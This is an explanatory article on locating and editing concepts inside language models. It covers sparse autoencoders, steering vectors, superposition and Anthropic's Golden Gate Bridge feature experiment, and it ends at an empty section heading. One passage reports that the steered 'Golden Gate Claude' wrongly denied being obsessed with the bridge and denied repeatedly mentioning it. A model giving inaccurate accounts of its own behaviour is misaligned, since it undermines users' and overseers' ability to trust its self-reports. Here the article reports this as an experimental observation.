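# Features as manipulable units inside language models: the evidence that concepts can be located and causally edited

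## What a feature is and what it takes to locate and edit one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, whose meanings no engineer chooses in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these internal computations, have found quantities inside language models that rise and fall with a recognisable concept, such as a language, a person or a landmark. In some cases, they have changed what a model writes by changing the quantity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. How much such an experiment proves depends on what the researchers measured, what they changed, and where in the model they did it.

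### How a text passes through a transformer

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token. GPT-2 small, a public model from OpenAI that runs on an ordinary computer, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in this model. In each layer, attention heads first carry information from one token position to another, so that the position of "is" can take in something about "France". Then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

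h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the residual stream at any layer is the token's first vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added to it (apart from a rescaling step), so we can ask what each component contributed.

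Inside the MLP, one matrix turns the 768 numbers into a much longer list, with one number for each neuron. A simple function then acts on each number separately; in the original design, it replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix turns the list back into 768 numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the position of "is" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should score near the top. Any number or list of numbers the network computes for a given input is called an activation.

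### Features as directions

Some single neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Much of the work has therefore moved from neurons to directions, although Barez and colleagues also cite recent findings in favour of neurons.

A direction d is a fixed list of numbers with as many entries as the activation, usually scaled to length 1. The amount of d in an activation h is the dot product d·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, with three numbers instead of 768, if d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h = (5, 2, 10), the amount is 3 + 0 + 8 = 11. Adding 4 units of d changes h to (7.4, 2, 13.2) and raises the amount to 15. In most of the experiments, a feature is such a direction together with its strength on a given token. In a real model, d can have hundreds or thousands of nonzero entries,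 so one feature may involve every number in the layer a little.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts take this form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some models place the days of the week around a circle, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to take up several dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

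Lee and colleagues want each claim limited to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. They describe a case in which the result also depended on how the concept was labelled. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes on its activations. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of the activations. The probes distinguished black discs from white with 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

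### Superposition and interference

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of human language plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the superposition hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

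A small example shows how. Take 100 dimensions and give each of 100 features an axis of its own. Now add a 101st feature whose direction has 0.1 in every entry. Its length is 1, and its dot product with each axis is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. (With the right pattern of plus and minus signs there is room for a hundred such extra directions, all at right angles to one another.)

Suppose a text contains only the 101st feature, at strength 5. Each of the other 100 features has a reading of 0.5, although none of them is present. This false reading is called interference, and it does little harm if the next layer ignores everything below 1. But suppose 20 of the first 100 features are present at strength 5 and the 101st is absent. The 101st feature's reading is 20 × 5 × 0.1 = 10, twice what it was when that feature was the only one present.

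A network can store more features than it has dimensions only if few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

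Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, and a dot product has to recover each of them to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k² log m. A modest increase in width therefore multiplies the number of features a layer can hold, but doubling the number that can be active at once takes about four times as many dimensions. Their proof also distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that best reads the feature off. Interference arises when the reading vector of one feature overlaps the added vector of another. The best detector for a concept is therefore not necessarily the right vector to add.

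Whether large language models work this way is an open question. Polysemantic neurons, which are often cited as evidence, can also arise without any crowding. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes make both neurons respond to both features. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Editing one feature is still likely to interfere with others. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), feature directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, and changing one disturbs any that are not perpendicular to it.

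### Two senses of "locate"

Locating a concept can mean finding a place in the architecture, such as a layer, component or token position, or finding a direction in activation space, which can involve every neuron in a layer. Munigety (2026), an independent researcher, did both for one task in *From Correlation to Cause*. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once.

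To find the location, Munigety used activation patching, which involved running the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the names, copying the output of one attention head from the first run into the second, and measuring how much of the difference in scores came back. Copying a single head in layer 9, at the last token, restored the whole difference (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is complete). This result identifies the location but not what the activations there mean. To find directions, Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the last token. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large set. Some of its features responded far more strongly to one particular name than to the others.

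Transformers often store the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, as Barez and colleagues warn.

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can get a direction more cheaply. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations at some layer over each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

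The result is a steering vector v, and adding a multiple of it while the model runs pushes the output towards the concept. The method cannot separate the difference the researcher intended to capture from other differences between the two sets. If the cheerful texts in the sample are mostly about holidays, v will partly represent holidays. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination by co-occurring factors as a risk even when the model has a clean direction for the concept.

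### The kinds of edit

Researchers make five kinds of change. In the table, s is the current strength of the feature and d has length 1.

| Edit | What changes | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h becomes h + αd, for a chosen α | More of d is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Clamping | h becomes h + (c − s)d, which holds the strength at c on every input | The behaviour follows the strength, whatever the text |
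| Ablation | The strength goes to zero or to a neutral average | The behaviour depended on the feature for these inputs |
| Swap | Concept A's direction comes out and concept B's goes in | Later layers take the concept from here and carry on with the substitute |
| Changing weights | A matrix in the model changes permanently | These weights can control the answer |

The effects of adding or clamping a feature depend on the size of the change. A large enough change moves the activation far outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's output may then reveal little about how it normally works. Ablation is hard to interpret when the behaviour survives, because the feature may play no part in that behaviour, or a second copy of the information may have compensated for the loss.

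The swap tests the most specific prediction: if we replace France with Italy partway through the computation, the model should answer "Rome". Damage to the model is unlikely to produce that answer, though almost any damage can stop it from answering "Paris". Unlike the other four interventions, a change to the weights lasts and applies to every later input. If it works, it shows that changing that matrix is one way to change the answer, but not whether the original knowledge was stored there.

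### Six tests

Suppose the candidate is a feature for French text. Its specificity is how reliably French is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when French is present. If it is active on 100 tokens and 95 of them are French, its specificity is 95%. If the sample contains 1,000 French tokens, its sensitivity is 9.5%, so calling it "the French feature" would overstate how much French it detects. Sensitivity is easy to forget because researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues set out to show two things about their features, that they were specific and that they influenced behaviour.

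Two further tests require editing the feature. The feature is sufficient if raising it makes the model write French where it would have written English, and necessary if removing it stops the model from writing French where it otherwise would. Barez and colleagues test sufficiency more strictly by replacing everything outside the component with activations from some reference input and checking whether the behaviour survives. They also recommend running the same tests on random components of equal size. This is sensible because removing a random part of a network can do damage too.

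An edit can also have off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the feature's label does not predict. Turning up a French feature might make the model worse at arithmetic, or lead it to bring up wine. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, and confusingly call the result "specificity". An effect of 0.6 on French and 0.1 on each of four controls gives a score of 0.6 out of a possible 1. The score misses effects on any behaviour not included in the controls, and nobody can list every behaviour of a language model.

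The last of the six tests is whether the model uses the feature when nobody is intervening. It is the hardest to pass, and most readers will assume an experiment has passed it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim is at the lowest level if some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. It reaches the fifth level if an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth if the account correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

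### Why a correlation does not establish use

A successful probe belongs near the bottom of that scale. It shows that a property of the text is recoverable from the activations, but Barez and colleagues give several reasons why the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself from whatever information the activations contain. One check for this is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is little evidence about the model.

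A feature can be highly selective and still have a limited effect on a model's output. Munigety found that the features for names in GPT-2 small were highly selective, but ablation lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.7 logits, compared with an average lead of 3.73. With fifteen of the features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right, so the features affected the output but were hardly necessary for the task. The most selective features tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), though a handful of features on one task in one small model is weak evidence for a general rule.

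A successful edit can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may act through a pathway unrelated to the concept's ordinary role. Suppose an activation is (x, y), where x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, y is 0 in all ordinary text, and the later layers read only y. The amount of the direction (0.7, 0.7) in the activation tracks the concept perfectly because of x, and adding the direction changes the output because of y. The feature therefore appears specific, sensitive and sufficient, even though the model does not use the concept at this point. Ablation is misleading too, since removing the direction from (1, 0) gives roughly (0.5, −0.5), which changes y. Patching in the whole activation reveals the mistake, because replacing (0, 0) with (1, 0) from a text with the concept leaves the output unchanged.

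## How the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found and what it responds to

Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, which gave them millions of unlabelled candidate features. They then looked for features that a person could recognise, rather than starting from the bridge. Sparse autoencoders can therefore reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, whereas a steering vector needs a concept chosen in advance. The weakness of this method is that researchers label a feature only after finding it, by reading texts on which it is active, and the label can be wrong or too generous.

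Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already used the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Until Templeton's team published its results in May 2024 (a preprint followed in May 2026), it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h from the language model and computes a strength for every feature:

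f_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

Here e_i is the encoder's learned vector for feature i, and b_i is a learned offset. The max turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. If b_i is negative, the dot product must exceed a positive threshold before the feature becomes active.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

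The vector c is the same for every token. Each feature i has one vector for reading (e_i) and another for writing (d_i), a distinction that Garg and colleagues draw in their proof. "The direction of the feature" normally means d_i.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes feature strengths, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could switch on thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything.

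Suppose activations have two dimensions and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The activation (6, 8) equals 6 of the first direction plus 8 of the second, or 10 of the third alone. Both versions reconstruct it perfectly, but at λ = 5 the penalty is 5 × (6 + 8) = 70 for the two-feature version and 5 × 10 = 50 for the one-feature version. Training therefore tends to give a recurring pattern its own direction.

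The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strengths of features that stay on. If only the third feature is on, at strength f, the loss is (10 − f)² + 5f, which is smallest at f = 7.5 rather than 10. The autoencoder therefore understates the strength by 2.5, and a feature whose true strength is below 2.5 goes to zero. This is how the penalty turns most features off. Templeton and colleagues call the understatement shrinkage and believe that it does significant harm.

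The second term includes the lengths |d_i| because, if it penalized the strengths alone, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every length, which would halve the penalty without changing ĥ.

The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the activations, so the team first multiplies them all by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports results for different values of λ in a small four-layer model with 131,072 features. At λ = 2, about 82 features were active per token, with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.10. At λ = 5, about 33 were active, with an error of 0.16, and at λ = 10, about 9 were active, with an error of 0.25. The team used λ = 5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. There is no agreed way to tell which setting is right, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to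 compare with. Dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to contain features that people could interpret, so the team used the loss as a proxy for interpretability.

### Three dictionaries from one layer

A dictionary is the full set of features that one trained autoencoder has learned. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders using text similar to part of the model's training data. They used no images and none of the dialogues that Anthropic uses to turn the raw model into an assistant. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

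| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Nearly two thirds of the largest dictionary was therefore useless or almost useless. Some features counted as dead may just be rare, since a feature active once in 30 million tokens would usually not activate in a sample of 10 million. The team hoped better training would reduce the number of dead features. In Anthropic's earlier runs, with dictionaries of up to a few million features, under 1% were dead.

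In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could also contain information about the bridge.

The team trained all three dictionaries on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, for three reasons. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers build jointly should appear there as a single feature. And the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts, with less of the raw wording of the input or output. These reasons are sensible, but the team chose the layer and discovered only the direction, so its results do not show that the model stores the Golden Gate Bridge concept specifically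 in the middle layer, or that the concept is absent ten layers earlier.

### Picking the feature out with one prompt

Nobody can read through 34 million features. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with short prompts, helped by labels that a language model had written for the features. For the bridge, one prompt was enough. They gave Sonnet the words "The Golden Gate Bridge" and ranked the features of the largest dictionary by their strength on "Bridge". The top five respond to:

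1. the Golden Gate Bridge (feature number 31,164,353)
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages, as in "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the narrowest and strongest of several features with overlapping meanings that are active when the model reads the bridge's name. The smallest dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge as well as the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

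The search is harder when the strongest features on a prompt concern punctuation, grammar or a specific word, as they often do. The team then used a set of prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and removed those also active on unrelated prompts. This filtering mattered most for pictures, because some features respond to almost any image. After the team removed features active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was again number 31,164,353. Two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers came next, then one for landmarks and nature trails.

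### What the strong activations respond to

Nearly all the texts that activate the feature most strongly refer to the bridge. To check more than a few examples, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, score about 1,000 activations of the feature using a rubric they wrote. A score of 3 means the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text, and a 2 means the connection is loose or lies in the words nearby. A 1 means the concept is only vaguely related to the text or appears elsewhere in the passage, and a 0 means it is irrelevant throughout. Opus rated the texts behind strong activations as highly consistent with the label in every case.

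*Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude to interpret Claude, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts as a complication for its interpretability results. For a landmark with an unmistakable name this is a minor worry. Anyone can read the examples, and the team checked a number of scores by hand. It would be more serious for a feature with a label like "inner conflict", where a reader could argue about nearly every score. The bridge was also an easy case by design. The team selected it and three other features for this test because their meanings looked straightforward, and did not offer them as typical of the dictionary. (It did find, in a separate comparison, that randomly chosen features scored as more specific than randomly chosen neurons.)

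Many of the top texts contain the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", so a feature that responded only to that phrase would also score well. A test in other languages makes this explanation unlikely. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

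The feature is also active on photographs of the bridge, which is more surprising because the autoencoder was never trained on activations from images. Sonnet itself must therefore represent a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it in partly the same way, and the autoencoder must have found some of what the two sets of activations share. The researchers picked the photographs by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, so these examples show that the feature generalises to images but not how reliably it does so.

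### The objection from weak activations

The feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens. Weaker activations occur on other monuments, similar bridges and related tourist attractions, and some occur on text with no visible connection to any of these.

One early critic pointed out that these weak activations are typical. On the team's own plot of the scores, the median activation of the bridge feature is rated irrelevant, so if the feature is active on a randomly chosen token, the text is probably not about the bridge. The critic accepted that the label fits the highest activations, but thought that naming a feature after its extremes misrepresents what it usually does. This was easy to miss because the labels came from the top examples, and the team drew its other samples from equally wide bands of activation strength, so a band with very few activations got as much space as the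 band that held most of them.

Templeton and colleagues had offered two answers in advance. One is that the largest activations have the most impact on what the model does. For a single token, this follows almost directly from the decoder, because a feature active at strength f adds f times its direction to the output. It is less obvious over a whole body of text, because many weak activations can add up. Suppose 900 activations have strength 1 and 100 have strength 20. The median is 1, but the strong activations supply 2,000 of the total 2,900, or 69%. If the strong ones had strength 5, they would supply only 36%. The team did not report this share for the bridge feature, and it would be more useful than the median.

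The other answer is that weak activations often mark related ideas. For instance, the bridge feature seems to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a transit infrastructure feature is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This is a fair point about many weak activations, but the objection concerns those that score 0 on the rubric, and a text about a similar bridge should score at least 1. The team's other suggestions are more plausible for the activations that score 0. Features that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another, the autoencoder may have failed to separate two features, or the label may slightly misdescribe what the feature does.

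A similar mixture appears in other models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations are on text about nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to be on the related topic of international conflict in general. Another feature is most active on text about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include some texts about other spacecraft, but also the word "shuttle" in contexts unrelated to space and "enterprise" in references to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise.

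Rounding weak activations down to zero removes much of the problem. The team had seen that this can improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error, and Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later included a separate threshold for each feature in Anthropic's training setup. For the bridge feature, the label still holds at high activations, and the steering experiment clamps the feature at ten times its observed maximum, far above the weak range. The objection is more serious for anyone who lists the 200 or 300 features active on a token and reads their labels as a description of what the model is processing, because the labels of the weakly active features will mislead them.

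### How often the feature misses the bridge

The scoring test started from tokens on which the feature was active, so it could not reveal texts about the bridge on which the feature was inactive. Templeton and colleagues barely measured sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates on text about the bridge. They offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and left the rest to future work because they had found it hard to produce text about a concept without bias. A feature may also be inactive on many texts that fit its label because the label is too broad for what the feature represents.

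Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. For each feature, they took 15 snippets of text that activated it, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Most features in their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, did well. But of 1,347 features with a high interpretability score, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, and 23 failed on at least 80%. Bad test texts did not explain these failures, because human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

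Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The bridge feature comes from a different model, but its dictionary is more than thirty times larger still, so we can't assume that the feature catches every mention of the bridge. We also can't estimate its sensitivity from this trend, because Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and a feature for one bridge may well be rarer than that.

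One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a broad feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a narrower one, such as one for algebra, is active. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is usually larger for two active features than for one. Similarly, once the dictionary is big enough to have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, a feature for San Francisco could stop activating on sentences about the bridge.

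### Neighbours and splitting

Templeton and colleagues compared the directions in the dictionary using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after both are scaled to length 1. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Anthropic's announcement of the work also listed nearby features for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

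The training loss contains no information about geography or film, so the arrangement of neighbouring features must come from the model's activations. This arrangement is mild evidence that the labels are right, since a mislabelled feature would be unlikely to have such fitting neighbours. Turning up the bridge feature will also tend to raise close neighbours such as Alcatraz, because their directions are not perpendicular to it.

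What counts as one feature depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had a single "San Francisco" feature in this neighbourhood. It split into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original and close to it in direction. Bricken and colleagues had already named this pattern "feature splitting". Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. For example, the two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature that has no counterpart in the smallest.

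Feature splitting makes it hard to claim that the researchers found the model's own unit for the bridge. A dictionary ten times larger might divide feature 31,164,353 into one feature for the bridge as a tourist sight, another for its traffic and a third for its engineering. That would not show that the model itself makes these divisions, and dictionaries trained on the same model can produce different ones.

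### Which concepts get a feature at all

The bridge probably has a feature because it is famous. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had features by giving Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater decided whether any singled out the concept. With this kind of search, the team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them.

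Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found a similar pattern in all four. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which for the largest dictionary was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The frequencies are rough because the team counted them by searching for each name as a separate word, so a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The autoencoders and Sonnet learned from similar text, so it is also unclear whether the frequency that matters is the one in the autoencoder's training data or in Sonnet's.

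Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of why a concept's frequency should affect whether it gets a feature. Each concept is either present or absent, and concept i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens. Each appearance adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no feature for the concept, but only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1 in this model, if it has one. A feature for concept i reduces the average loss per token by p_i(1 − λ). An autoencoder with room for N features does best by using them for the N most common concepts, and a larger one adds the next most common.

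The same model also gives a reason to doubt that making a dictionary larger will be enough to capture the rarer concepts. Some concepts take several values, such as the days of the week, which some models place around a circle. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with more features, each responsible for a shorter arc. If the concept is common enough, this can lower the loss more than adding a first feature for a rare concept. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which only the most common concept had a loss that kept falling slowly as it received more features. The dictionary ended up with features for just 3 million concepts. They could not establish whether this happens in real dictionaries. When they trained small autoencoders on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic,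 extra features soon stopped lowering the loss and the problem did not arise.

A model may still have a concept that lacks its own feature, and the dictionary may still capture that concept through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. A borough without its own feature could be represented in the same way. An experiment like the one on the bridge would then need to change several features together.

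The team thinks Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than its dictionaries contain. It estimated that finding all the features in every layer with its methods at the time would take much more computing power than training the model took.

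## What happened when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was turned up

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the bridge feature influences what Claude 3 Sonnet writes. They changed the feature's strength while the model was answering questions and checked whether the answers changed as expected from the feature's label.

### How clamping works

Let x be the activation at the model's middle layer for one token. The dictionary rebuilds most of x but not all of it, so the procedure starts by splitting x into the rebuilt part and an error:

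x = x̂ + error

Here x̂ is the decoder's output, to which each feature i contributes its strength f_i(x) times its decoder vector d_i, scaled to length 1. To clamp feature i, the team replaces f_i(x) with a chosen value c, leaves the other strengths and the error alone, and runs the later layers on the result. The rebuilt part changes by (c − f_i(x))d_i and nothing else changes, so the new activation is

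x′ = x + (c − f_i(x))d_i

If the team threw the error away, the model might behave oddly for reasons unconnected with the bridge.

On most text the bridge feature is inactive, so f_i(x) is zero and clamping simply adds the fixed vector c·d_i, just as with a steering vector.

The team clamps the feature at every token, in both the user's question and the reply. The layers before the middle one run as usual, but their input includes what the model has already written. So once the word "bridge" is in the reply, some of the later mentions of the bridge are the normal continuation of a text about a bridge.

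Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of the highest activation they observed for the feature in the dictionary's training data. They can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which pushes x the opposite way along d_i, although the encoder never outputs a negative strength.

These multiples describe what the team writes into the activation. The encoder might read back a different number, because it uses a different vector from the one used for writing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, had to write about 3.5 units along the decoder vector of one feature in Gemma 2 2B to raise the encoder's reading by 1.

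### How big the push is

Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions in Sonnet's residual stream, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10,000. The team scales activations so that a typical x has a length of about the square root of that number, or 100. Suppose also that the bridge feature's observed maximum is 20, and that the current token has nothing to do with bridges, so that x is perpendicular to d_i.

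| Clamp | Push | Length of x′ | Angle between x and x′ | Original x as a share of the new length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 | 102 | 11° | 98% |
| 5× | 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 10× | 200 | 224 | 63° | 45% |
| 100× | 2,000 | 2,002 | 87° | 5% |

At 10×, the push is twice as long as the activation it changes. On a token where the feature already has strength 15, the push is 185 instead of 200. The last column matters because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. If Sonnet does this, everything else the model has computed about the token shrinks to 45% of its usual size at 10× and almost vanishes at 100×.

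Published experiments on open models use pushes of this order of magnitude. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that activations at the layers they edited had average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their largest single-feature pushes were 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, or 29% to 63% of those lengths. Che and Li describe an earlier experiment on Gemma that used a push about twice the activation's length, as in the invented example here.

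### Golden Gate Claude

When asked "what is your physical form?", Sonnet normally answers that it has none because it is an AI model. With the bridge feature at 10×, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic described the model as "effectively obsessed" because it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. Setting a transit infrastructure feature to 5× had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge in a reply that would not otherwise have included one.

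Later that week, in May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours, calling it Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking it for names for a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and leaving the bridge accessible to pedestrians.

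In these replies, the model did more than name the bridge. It worked the toll into a budget and the fog into a recipe, so the later layers combined the added direction with the user's request. If the direction had only raised the score of the word "Golden", the model probably would not have written a story about a car.

However, the model did not always claim to be the bridge. A user called riceissa posted *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), a long conversation in which the model gave its name as Claude and wrote that it had no physical form. It also wrongly denied being obsessed with the bridge, and then wrongly denied that it kept mentioning it. The public version may have used a strength lower than 10×, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify it.

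riceissa then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. It accepted, promising not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". It kept losing, but the rule did have some effect. For four replies in a row it avoided the bridge's full name, and one of them mentioned only fog, sunshine and the wind in the bay area. Clamping fixes the strength of one feature at one layer, and the later layers can still take an instruction into account when they turn that feature into words.

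### Why it takes ten times the maximum

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. The strength required varied between features, and they typically tried values from −10× to 10×. At around 100× in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. We would expect this if the clamped feature overwhelms everything else in the activation.

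The researchers suspect that large values are necessary because they change only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, related features are active together, as several are when Sonnet reads the bridge's name. If five such features each had strength 15 and contributed equally to making Sonnet talk about the bridge, one alone would need strength 75 to have the same effect.

The team did not test this explanation, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have relevant results from Qwen3-1.7B. They picked three features associated with philosophical talk and added them while the model answered practical requests, such as one for a soup recipe. With all three features at 500, 32 of 36 replies (89%) contained philosophical vocabulary, compared with none of 45 when one feature was added at 500. A fairer comparison is with the single feature at 1,000, because that push is about as large as the three combined,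 and 25 of 45 replies (56%) then contained the vocabulary. Related features therefore had more effect together than one did alone, as the explanation predicts. This support is only mild, because the text at these strengths was very repetitive, with about a third of its usual variety of words.

If the guess is right, the bridge feature, at the strengths it has in ordinary text, usually cannot make the model write about the bridge without the other features that are normally active with it. That would also limit what the bridge experiment shows.

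### Inventing a bug and ignoring one

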